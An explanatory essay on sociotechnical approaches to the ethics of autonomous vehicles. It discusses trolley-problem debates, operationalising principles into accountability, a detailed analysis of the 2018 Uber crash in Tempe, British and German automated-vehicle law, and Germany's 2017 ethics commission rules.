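# Sociotechnical principles for the ethics of autonomous vehicles and other AI technologies

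## What makes a principle sociotechnical

An autonomous vehicle is a car, bus or lorry that software can drive for part or all of a journey. Since the mid-2010s, philosophers, engineers and lawmakers have argued about how these vehicles should behave, whom they may put at risk, and who should be held responsible when one injures somebody. The sociotechnical approach starts from the fact that the software operates on roads that a highway authority designed, under traffic laws, and among people with their own habits, whereas much of the debate treats the vehicle as a lone decision-maker.

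A wide city street might have a crossing with a signal but no barrier or island. The walk light comes on so rarely that local people have stopped waiting for it. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and at night a car's sensors detect a person in dark clothing later than they would by day. If a car hits someone there, the sensors, the signal timing, the speed limit and the habit of crossing on red all contributed. The remedies are spread across these factors too. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so lowering the limit to 30 km/h would cut it by nearly two thirds, which would be hard to match with better software.

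The whole arrangement is a sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and surroundings that help determine what it does. In *Leveraging socio-technical systems to tackle grand challenges*, Davis, Hughes and colleagues (2025) sort the parts into social ones (people, culture, goals) and technical ones (technologies, processes, infrastructure). They stress that changing any part affects the others, sometimes in unintended ways.

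A principle is a general statement of what a system, or the people responsible for it, ought to do. It is sociotechnical mainly because of the range of people who have to act on it, and less because of its wording. Transparency, for example, can be read narrowly as calling for software that can show the grounds for its outputs. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, concluded that technical features alone cannot provide transparency. Other people in the system have to help explain its behaviour, and users need some idea of whose interests shaped its design and training.

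### From coal mines to design principles

The sociotechnical idea comes from British workplaces after the Second World War. In 1946 a group of therapists and researchers who had helped soldiers return to civilian life founded the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London. They hoped to apply the methods they had used with soldiers to industrial work, which they thought degraded people in the lower ranks. Mumford writes in *Socio-Technical Design* that the movement always aimed for "joint optimization" of the social and technical systems, meaning that whoever brings in a machine should give equal weight to the people around it. Early evidence came from coal mining, where new machinery took the variety out of miners' jobs. Motivation fell, absenteeism rose, and the mines got less use out of the machinery as a result, as McKay, Davis and colleagues (2020) recount in *Designing Socio-Technical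 Systems*.

In 1976 Albert Cherns, an associate of the institute, set out nine design principles. One, minimal critical specification, is that designers should specify only what is essential. In practice this often meant giving a work group clear goals and letting its members choose the method. Another is that information should go first to the people who can act on it, and only then to management. The last, incompletion, is that design never ends, because conditions change. These principles apply fairly easily to traffic. A law can require a vehicle to give way without specifying which sensor it uses, and an approval that made sense in spring may no longer be suitable once roadworks begin in autumn.

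Chris Clegg's principles, published in 2000, put more weight on the designers. McKay and colleagues list seven overarching ones, among them that design is systemic, that values and mindsets are central to it, and that it involves making choices. One such choice is which tasks to give to people and which to machines. Engineers often make it by default, automating whatever they can and leaving people the rest, such as watching over a partly automated car.

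Mumford judged that few of the companies that adopted sociotechnical principles in the 1970s had any long-term success. Norway wrote the principles into law, giving workers a right to demand jobs with variety, learning and some power to make decisions. In Italy, unions pressed reluctant employers to try similar experiments, but the employers returned to the old, tightly controlled methods after the economic crisis of 1974, which suggests that such principles last about as long as their supporters have the power to enforce them.

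Cherns and Clegg also wrote mainly about employees and users, whom a firm can at least find and consult. Pedestrians are harder to find and consult because they never joined the system. Even specialists overlook people. Davis and colleagues describe an Australian project for a robot that drives long screws into timber boards. The engineers brought in sociotechnical researchers, and the team talked to people from the construction industry, but not to construction workers.

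### The terms of automated driving

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, such as certain roads, weather and hours. These conditions make up its operational design domain (ODD). The standard scale of automation, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from 0 to 5. *Driving in the Dark* (Stone, Santoni de Sio and Vermaas, 2019) explains the most important levels. At level 3, the system drives but a human must take over on request. At level 4, it needs no human supervision within particular settings, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere.

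When an ADS cannot or should not continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a safe stop. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere, usually looking at the vehicle's camera images, advises the ADS on a situation it cannot resolve, without taking over the driving. A safety case is a structured argument, with claims and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. In its account of the draft UN rules on automated driving, the law firm Sidley links the safety case to in-service monitoring, in which the manufacturer keeps collecting and reporting data after approval and uses it to revise its account of the hazards. In the United States, updated federal guidance on remote assistance and the safety case is still pending. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the road safety regulator NHTSA listed both in July 2026 as possible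 chapters of that guidance and planned to take comments until July 2027.

### The trolley problem on the road

Much of the ethical writing on these vehicles has concerned a single decision by a single machine. Its model is a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. A trolley's brakes fail, and the driver can either stay on the track and kill five workmen or steer on to another track and kill one. In a version for cars by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, the car can carry on and kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) still treats every junction where a collision is imminent as some form of trolley problem. It proposes to train the vehicle's choices on human preference judgements, under either a utilitarian rule of fewest casualties or a Kantian ban on using people as mere instruments.

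Some critics object on practical grounds. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, because of tyre grip and the limits of what sensors can establish. If Davnall is right, a single car has no dilemma to solve. Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, surveyed people's preferences under time pressure and with more than two options. People's answers changed, so it is risky to base policy on the simpler surveys. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, point to conflicts in ordinary driving, where a human will bend a traffic rule for safety or efficiency but an automated vehicle often appears to stick to it.

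Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, go further and object to the unit of analysis. Their example is Jean Valjean, who in *Les Misérables* steals a loaf to feed his sister's family. They fault the society that left Valjean with only wrong options, and pass no judgement on the theft itself. They observe that driving schools teach mundane norms, such as keeping off the phone, rather than grand dilemmas, and they call opinion surveys about dilemmas "little more than parlor games". That remark is too harsh on the surveys. The largest, the Moral Machine, drew in millions of people, and *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) credits this research with letting the policy debate begin before the vehicles were on the road.

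Chopra and Singh would examine the norms among owners, manufacturers, road authorities and regulators, and who may call whom to account. They define a sociotechnical system as ethical, at a given time and from the point of view of given values, if and only if its outcomes align with those values at that time. Obeying every norm is therefore not enough. A manufacturer that listens to passengers' conversations to target advertising may break no written rule and still violate their privacy. A system can also stop being ethical when its governors fail to notice that its outcomes have drifted from those values.

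The definition's weakness is that it takes the values as given. Two groups that judge the same streets by different values can reach opposite verdicts, and under the definition both are correct. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, accept the shift from the single agent ("micro ethics") to the governance of the system ("macro ethics"). But they think that to settle such conflicts fairly, governors will need philosophical principles, which trolley cases are meant to test.

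Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, uses this point to defend trolley cases. Keeling thinks that real vehicles could meet such cases but grants, for the sake of argument, that they never will. The ideal gas law helps to predict how real gases behave even though no gas is ideal. Similarly, a simplified case isolates one morally relevant property at a time. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A nearby car could brake, and the crowd would die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the motorcyclist but saving the crowd. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling considers braking permissible, so something else must matter too, perhaps the difference between killing and letting die.

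The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids had objected that trolley cases assume certain outcomes while real collisions involve risk. Keeling answers with standard decision theory. Let ωᵢ stand for each way the world might be, cr(ωᵢ) for the degree of belief that it is that way, and u(xᵢ) for the moral value of the outcome that an action would then have. The usual rule selects the action with the highest expected value:

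Σ cr(ωᵢ) · u(xᵢ)

Risk enters through cr. Trolley cases bear only on u, which represents what should count and how much, and that question is the same with or without risk.

The formula also shows a limit of the argument. Keeling mentions the everyday case of deciding how hard to brake near a crossing when a pedestrian may step out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hitting the pedestrian counts as −1,000. Hard braking always prevents the collision but counts as −5, for the jolt and the danger from the car behind. Keeping speed counts as 0 if the pedestrian stays put. Hard braking is then the better choice whenever the chance of someone stepping out exceeds 5 in 1,000. The ratio of 5 to 1,000 is a moral judgement that somebody has to make. But the chance of someone stepping out depends on the signal timing and on local habit, and the severity of a collision depends on the speed limit.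 The software takes these as inputs, and only a road authority or a legislature can change them.

Keeling gives up using trolley cases as inputs to an algorithm that would select whom to hit. Such an algorithm would need knowledge that the vehicle will not have, and it would rely on explicit rules, whereas engineers mostly use learned networks. That leaves trolley cases as advice for a design process that engineers, philosophers and others share, which is close to what the critics want. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* adds a legal point from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, that a car in San Francisco or Guangzhou is subject to criminal law, which a thought experiment can ignore. Rare dilemmas are a poor starting point for everything else, but they still need an answer, since the software will do something in them whether or not anyone thought about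 it beforehand.

### Four guidelines for the whole system

A broader starting point came from Delft. Santoni de Sio (2016), in *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, a white paper for the Dutch road authority Rijkswaterstaat, complained that the dilemmas assume one distant future, with fully autonomous cars in mixed traffic, and one issue within it. The Dutch ministry had divided the ethical questions into three levels: the behaviour of the vehicle, the regulation of traffic and the effects on society. Santoni de Sio urged it to study all three at once, because officials can hardly judge a technical choice about the vehicle without knowing what they want from the switch to automation as a whole. Stone and colleagues later adapted the paper's recommendations into four guidelines:

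1. Attend to the whole process of automation and to every degree of it, and not only to the driverless car at the end.
2. Go beyond the programming of collisions and design the entire sociotechnical system, including infrastructure, law, social norms and education.
3. Count justice, privacy, inclusion and the environment among the values at stake, as well as life and limb.
4. Try to resolve moral conflicts through design, before they turn into dilemmas on the road.

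The first guideline has been largely accurate so far. Santoni de Sio expected that for ten to fifteen years automated driving would involve a human driver or supervisor in some way and would stay within specific operating conditions. Waymo's robotaxis, which were carrying passengers in San Francisco without a driver by 2024, fit the second expectation because they keep to a defined area, and partly fit the first because remote staff assist them.

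For the other three, Stone and colleagues use street lighting as a test. Lighting helps drivers to see, but it also uses energy, harms wildlife and human health, and hides the night sky. About 30 per cent of outdoor lighting in the United States is wasted, at a cost of some $7 billion a year. A level 4 vehicle with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, needs little or no light, so highways and car parks could go dark with less risk to safety. The proposal has technical gaps, such as how the vehicle would read signs or spot debris and animals. It also has a social problem, which Stone and colleagues acknowledge. Wealthy districts might darken their access roads and so shut out anyone without an expensive car, in which case a conflict between darkness and equal access would largely replace the one between darkness and safety.

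### From a principle to someone who answers for it

Guidelines this general don't bind anyone until someone turns them into duties that others can check. This process, called operationalisation, needs a specific requirement, a measure of compliance and evidence open to inspection. These three connect the principle to an answerable party, forming a chain of five links. For "protect pedestrians" at the crossing described above, the chain might run as follows.

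| Link | Question | "Protect pedestrians" |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | What ought to happen? | People can cross the street without a vehicle injuring them. |
| Requirement | What must someone do? | The ADS must drive near crossings at least as safely as a competent human driver. The road authority must keep the signal and markings in order and the wait short. |
| Measure | How much is enough? | Injuries and near misses per million kilometres, against human drivers on the same streets; average wait at the signal. |
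| Evidence | What can an outsider check? | Results from simulation, test track and road; data recorded on board; incident reports after approval; signal logs. |
| Answerable party | Who must explain a failure? | The manufacturer for the ADS, the operator for remote staff and upkeep, the road authority for the crossing. |

The vehicle's side of the table resembles the UN rules that UN News (2026) described in June. Those rules require vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human and to be tested in simulation, on the track and on real roads. They also require continuous monitoring and reporting, and a data recorder on board. The matching UN regulation was still a draft when the United Nations (2026) gave notice of it, and it counts as adopted unless countries block it within six months. The duties that UN News lists fall on the manufacturer. Other bodies set signal timing and speed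 limits under other laws, so a manufacturer can meet all of its duties while the crossing stays dangerous.

The injury rate can also be a poor measure of how well a company protects pedestrians. Serious injuries are rare per kilometre, so a small fleet may have to drive for a long time before its rate is reliable, and near misses have to be used instead. A company can also improve its rate by excluding busy streets from its vehicles' operational design domain (ODD). This protects pedestrians on those streets from the company's own vehicles but doesn't otherwise make them safer.

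Chopra and Singh are especially useful on the last link, accountability, because they distinguish it from traceability, penalties and blame. A log may show which component failed, but a hospital must answer for a leak of patient records even when nobody can trace the attacker. If a fine settles the matter, the rule becomes "comply or pay", and a company that pays doesn't have to explain anything. To separate accountability from blame, they describe a lender whose algorithm rejects creditworthy black applicants although it uses no racial criterion. The regulator calls the lender to account, finds no negligence and clears it. The lender still had to answer, and the regulator can go on to close the gap in the rules and require quarterly reports on outcomes. Similarly, a manufacturer that met every requirement could still have to explain why people keep getting hurt at the crossing, and a good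 explanation might lead to a change to the signal.

Regulators have not settled how to divide this last link. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments for the next phase of the UN rules that would assign operational responsibilities to operators and design responsibilities to manufacturers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Under that division, the manufacturer would presumably have to explain a sensor that misses dark clothing, and the operator a remote assistant's bad advice.

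## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and the question of who is responsible

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Newsday (2023), this was the first time an autonomous test vehicle had killed anyone. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the system and take over if it failed.

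The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault, could reconstruct the software's behaviour to a fraction of a second from the car's own data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), remains the main source on the crash.

### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling just under the limit of 72 km/h (45 mph). Its radar detected Herzberg when she was about 107 metres ahead.

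| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and moving along the next lane |
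| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | 63 | – | Vasquez takes the wheel |

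The software predicted an object's path from its recorded movements and from a goal that depended on its type. For example, a vehicle in a lane had the goal of following that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its recorded movements. Herzberg walked steadily across the road for more than five seconds, but the software treated her as a series of new objects, most of them either stationary or driving along the next lane. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

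Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. They worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. So in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not warn the operator when that second began. After the delay, the car would brake if it could still prevent a collision within those limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

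The one-second delay, the strangest part of this design, probably didn't decide the outcome. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. A rough calculation suggests that if it had started braking then, within both limits, it would still have hit her at 50 to 55 km/h, because the second limit made the braking build up slowly. The car lost more time in the preceding 4.4 seconds, when the sensors had her in view but the software kept discarding its record of her movements. Uber later re-ran the crash in simulation with software that kept an object's history and allowed for people crossing anywhere. The simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and didn't hit her.

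The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking that could recognise pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variants of Herzberg's walk with the factory system on, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies, agreed with Volvo which system would have priority, and kept both running.

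The cabin camera recorded Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB concluded that her phone was there, streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. Her lawyers later said that she had been looking at a work messaging program, and that the show was playing on a different phone on the passenger seat. On either account, her eyes were off the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

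### Uber, Arizona and the road

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. This removed a second observer, whose presence would also discourage most people from watching television. Research on automation had long shown that people are poor at monitoring a system that rarely fails, and that they get worse as the system improves, an effect called automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving.

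Uber prohibited operators from using phones, had a camera in every car and could dismiss operators who broke the rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 who had done so, retrained nine and dismissed nine. But supervisors seldom checked the recordings for violations unless somebody had reported one, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. The division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. The NTSB attributed the weak supervision of operators to the division's inadequate safety culture.

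Arizona required very little of companies testing autonomous vehicles. Its governor had allowed testing by executive order in 2015, on condition that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, could direct the vehicle if necessary. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement from companies testing empty cars, but not from those with an operator on board. At the federal level, developers could send the road safety regulator NHTSA a voluntary self-assessment, which it did not evaluate. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, while California alone had issued testing permits to 62. NHTSA traditionally oversees vehicles and the states oversee drivers, a division that does not neatly fit a car driven by a computer while a person watches.

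The road also played a part. A landscaped median about 22 metres wide separated the two directions of traffic, and it had an X of red brick that looked like a footpath. Four signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 116 metres to the north. The next crosswalk was more than 800 metres to the south. Herzberg was breaking Arizona law by crossing where she did, and the NTSB thought methamphetamine had possibly impaired her judgement. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on. Uber had trained its operators with motorised dummies that stepped into the road away from crosswalks, but it had not prepared its software for such pedestrians. Operators told investigators that they met them routinely.

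*Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019) applied eight accident-analysis methods to the crash and preferred AcciMap, which shows the influences on an accident in a single diagram. The analyst lists everyone who shares responsibility for safety, at eight levels from equipment up to international bodies, then enters what each did or failed to do and draws arrows to show how these actions and failures influenced one another. The map of the Tempe crash shows several factors besides the operator's lapse. No national or international standard covered the testing of such cars. Arizona's governor had encouraged Uber to come to the state after the company refused to apply for a permit in California. The operator had to watch the road, judge the system and make notes at the same time. The paper's recommendations include compulsory permits, two operators with dual controls, and fences on medians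 where people naturally cross.

Stanton and Salmon write in *Actor Map and AcciMap* that the aim is to move attention from the driver and pedestrian to the wider influences that were necessary for the collision. But an arrow on the map is weak evidence that an influence was necessary. The map also uses the same kind of box for a missing international standard as for a phone in the operator's line of sight, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Because the 2019 analysis came out before the NTSB had finished its investigation, it treated the road as unlit. The NTSB found the street lights adequate, so there is little case for better lighting there. The approach is still useful for finding remedies, since most of those it produced don't depend on how much blame anyone deserves.

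### How the criminal case ended

The local prosecutor's office, in Maricopa County, had worked with Uber before and passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, concluded in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, and gave no reasons. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme.

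Polk also doubted that the video of the collision showed what a driver would have seen, and asked for an expert analysis. Herzberg becomes visible in the dashboard camera video only about two seconds before impact. In a police test on the same road at the same hour, an officer in the driver's seat saw a stand-in from 194 metres away. Better visibility would weaken Vasquez's statement to the police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere".

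Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one person in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

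This outcome fits traditional accounts of responsibility, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), describe people whose actions have well-defined, direct consequences. Looking at a phone for five seconds is such an action. The decision in the autumn to put one operator in each car instead of two is much harder to describe that way, although a second operator may well have prevented the crash.

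### Five rules for the people who make and use the system

A set of rules from 2010 was meant for cases like the Tempe crash. Philosophers, computer scientists, practitioners and lawyers began drafting them at a workshop, and Miller (2011) published an early version in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*. A "computing artifact" is anything that contains a running program. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf explain in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* that the rules belong to no professional body and that ordinary users can sign them too. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017) applied the rules to automated driving in *Self-Driving Cars*, a year before Herzberg died.

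Under Rule 1, the people who design, develop or deploy an artifact are morally responsible for it and its foreseeable effects, and share this responsibility with those who knowingly use it. Borenstein and colleagues expected disputes over what counts as foreseeable, but the question is fairly easy to settle for the Tempe crash. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company taught its operators to expect people crossing between junctions. Its engineers could foresee that a pedestrian would cross there, even though they could not have foreseen the exact sequence of misclassifications.

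Under Rule 2, shared responsibility is "not a zero-sum game", so one person's share does not shrink because more people are involved. On this view, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer were both right. Vasquez failed at her one job, but the engineers who limited the braking and the managers who removed the second operator were also responsible, and neither her part nor theirs reduces the other's responsibility. Her lawyer cited their part in asking for a lighter sentence. A judge can reasonably consider shared fault when setting a penalty, but the rule concerns who has to answer for the crash.

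Under Rule 3, people who knowingly use an artifact are responsible for that use. Vasquez had three weeks of training and knew that phones were forbidden, so the rule applies to her. Borenstein and colleagues worried about the word "knowingly", since a person in the car may not know when or how to intervene. That worry has some force here, because Vasquez was told to step in when a collision threatened, but the car gave no signal when it began the one-second period in which it would not brake. However, an operator watching the road would not have needed the signal.

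Under Rule 4, everyone involved should make a reasonable effort to consider the sociotechnical system around the artifact. Uber fell furthest short of this rule. It had mapped kerbs, signs and lane markings in great detail, but its software assigned pedestrians a crossing goal only if they were near a crosswalk. In effect, it used the traffic code to predict what people would do. The brick path, the distance to the next crosswalk and the experience of Uber's own operators all suggested that people would cross elsewhere.

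Rule 5, the last rule, forbids deceiving users about an artifact, its foreseeable effects or its surroundings. Nothing in the NTSB's findings indicates that Uber deceived its operators, so the rule adds little to the case. But the case does show a gap in the rule, because neither Herzberg nor the state of Arizona was a user. The rule does not cover silence towards the people who share the road, or the deception of regulators, which became the central issue after a crash in 2023.

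Borenstein and colleagues partly fill this gap by discussing people outside the vehicle. They start with the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car with a dangerously placed fuel tank. The philosopher Richard De George had argued that customers were entitled to know how safe the car was, but that regulators, not engineers, had the main duty to correct such faults. An entitlement of customers protects people who buy or ride in a car, and Herzberg had done neither. Borenstein and colleagues count pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists among the parts of the system that designers must consider, and warn that companies may advertise low risk to drivers and passengers. They would require each company to show, in monitored trials on test tracks, that its system will not make the roads less safe. Engineers would share this duty with managers and regulators, even under pressure from their employer.

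They compare such trials to those for new drugs. The comparison understates their case, because the pedestrians of Tempe, unlike people in a drug trial, had not been asked for their consent. A track test would probably have exposed the fault if it had included a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. Rule 4 applies here too, because somebody would have had to think of including that scenario.

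### Was the operator in control?

The idea of "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, tracing, requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for what it does.

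Uber's car failed at tracking. The plainest reason to slow down was that someone was walking across the road, but this did not affect the car's plans until 1.5 seconds before the impact. The car did respond to another human reason, the developers' wish to avoid false alarms. The operator was supposed to compensate for the car's failures. If she is counted as part of the system, the system tracked the right reasons only while she was watching the road, and Uber had done little to ensure that she was.

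The tracing condition gives a more mixed result. Vasquez knew the rules, had a clear view and could have taken over by touching the brake, so the crash traces to her. But she had no say in the design or the staffing, and she was doing a task that people are known to do badly. The engineers understood the braking limits but were not in the car. The managers chose to have one operator per car, but none of them had the full-time job of assessing how that would affect safety. Each of them met part of the condition. A car company could satisfy it much more clearly by giving one qualified person the authority to stop the tests.

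The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator with limited control takes the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the technology and its makers. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. The legal consequences in Tempe look much like this, because the operator has a criminal record and the company was never charged. The idea of limited control fits less well, since Vasquez could have prevented the crash simply by doing what her employer had told her to do. It seems fair to say that she deserved some of the blame, but she received nearly all of the criminal blame.

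### Naming one party in advance

A practical worry is that if responsibility extends to the operator, the engineers, the managers, the state, NHTSA and the city, each can blame the others and none has to change anything. Rule 2 forbids this reasoning, but nobody can enforce the rule. Arizona's conduct supports the worry. The NTSB named the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor, yet at the end of 2019 another company could still test there as Uber had.

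One reply is that people choose whether to allow such gaps. According to *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, if people release agents for which no human can fairly be held responsible, it will be because they decided to do without the social practices that assign responsibility. A legislature can instead name the answerable party before anything goes wrong. This doesn't change anyone else's moral responsibility, but victims and regulators will know whom to approach.

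Britain has done this in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for keeping the vehicle's driving safe and legal. Regulators can fine this entity, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A person in the driving seat while the system drives is a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives but must still respond to a request to take over and see to matters such as insurance. If a journey needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee it and deal with problems. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. When the government brought forward its first pilot services in June 2025, it said the whole Act would take effect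 in the second half of 2027.

Besides its ethical clauses, Germany's 2021 law divides duties among three parties. The manufacturer must assess the risks and show that the vehicle is secure against attack. The keeper, who runs the vehicle on their own account, must maintain it and is liable up to a fixed limit for the harm it causes, even if the keeper is not at fault. In a robotaxi service, the keeper would usually be the operating company. The "technical supervisor" is a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle all the time, but must act when it reports a problem.

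Britain deals with the crumple zone by largely shifting blame from the person in the driving seat to an organisation. Germany makes the keeper pay but also gives a named individual remote duties, often with only the vehicle's own signals to go on. If a supervisor approves a bad manoeuvre because of a misleading camera image, a prosecutor could see the supervisor as the natural person to charge, as Arizona's prosecutors saw Vasquez.

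Neither law would clearly have helped Vasquez, because both assign these roles mainly for vehicles that have passed an approval process. Uber's car was a prototype, and in a British trial of such a car the safety driver still has a driver's duties. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to apply for a permit before testing. The developer would explain in its application how it will manage the risk of crashes and of inattentive operators, and a group of experts would assess the application before the state issued a permit. Under this rule, Uber would have had to explain to someone outside the company, before the first drive, why one person in the car was enough.

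## Germany's ethics rules and their passage into law

In Tempe, Uber's engineers decided how to weigh false alarms against a pedestrian's safety, and nobody outside the company had to approve the result. Germany had already begun a different approach. In 2016 its transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed a committee to write ethical guidelines for automated driving, and in 2021 parliament turned some of them into law. The European Union then adopted much of the same wording. In the process, some principles became legal duties for manufacturers, while others, including the most disputed one, were dropped.

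### Fourteen members and twenty rules

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) first met in September 2016 and published its report the following June. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The other 13 members included academics in philosophy, law and technology assessment, an auxiliary bishop, a retired federal prosecutor and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The heads of the German Automobile Club and of the federation of consumer organisations were also members. No member came from an organisation for pedestrians or cyclists, although several of the rules concern them.

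Most of the 20 rules have little to do with dilemmas. Rule 5 requires designers to prevent critical situations, by means that include restricting vehicles to surroundings they can control, signals that warn people at risk, and "intelligent" roads. Rule 10 moves accountability from the motorist to manufacturers, operators, and the bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. A road authority would therefore share accountability for a badly designed crossing.

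The rules also require that it always be clear whether the human or the system is driving, and that the system be designed so that it almost never hands control to the human abruptly. Under the rules, users decide what happens to their vehicle's data, and central control of all traffic is ethically questionable unless it can exclude total surveillance. Driving lessons should cover automated systems.

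### Positive risk balance

Under Rule 2, the state may license these vehicles only if they promise to reduce harm compared with human driving, a condition called a "positive balance of risks". Risks that no technology can remove are no obstacle under Rule 3 as long as the balance is positive. Rule 6 adds that introducing automation may even be an ethical duty if it could prevent a great deal of harm. But the Ethics Commission opposed forcing people to use it, and wrote that no ethical rule always places safety before freedom.

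The condition is sensible, but it doesn't specify what counts as human driving. The average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a system could beat the average and still drive worse than a careful person.

Automated vehicles could reduce total deaths while increasing the risk to some road users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over a certain distance human drivers kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians and cyclists, while automated vehicles kill 30 and 50. Total deaths fall from 100 to 80, so the balance of risks is positive, but pedestrians and cyclists face 25% more risk. Part of Rule 9 seems to forbid this, because it prohibits people who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who are not involved. The rules contain no method for measuring how risk is distributed among these groups, though researchers later used a driving algorithm to do so.

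### Life before property and animals

When harm is unavoidable, Rule 7 gives human life top priority, so the software must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. Where no person is at risk, the Ethics Commission would put highly developed animals ahead of ordinary property, so a car should hit a fence rather than a dog.

The members knew that the rule could go wrong. Hitting a road tanker might cause an oil spill, and hitting a power installation might cut off a city's electricity, which could injure more people than the car would have. They kept the rule because engineers could build it and it would reduce harm in most cases, whereas no software existed that could forecast every indirect consequence. Their decision was reasonable, because a rule that is usually right and can be checked is probably more useful here than a better one that nobody can implement.

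### Whose lives, and how many

Choices between one human life and another are much harder. The Ethics Commission describes a car on a hillside road that detects children playing ahead. A human driver would decide for themselves whether to go over the cliff to spare the children. If a programmer has made that decision in advance, someone else has decided on the driver's death, even if the decision was correct.

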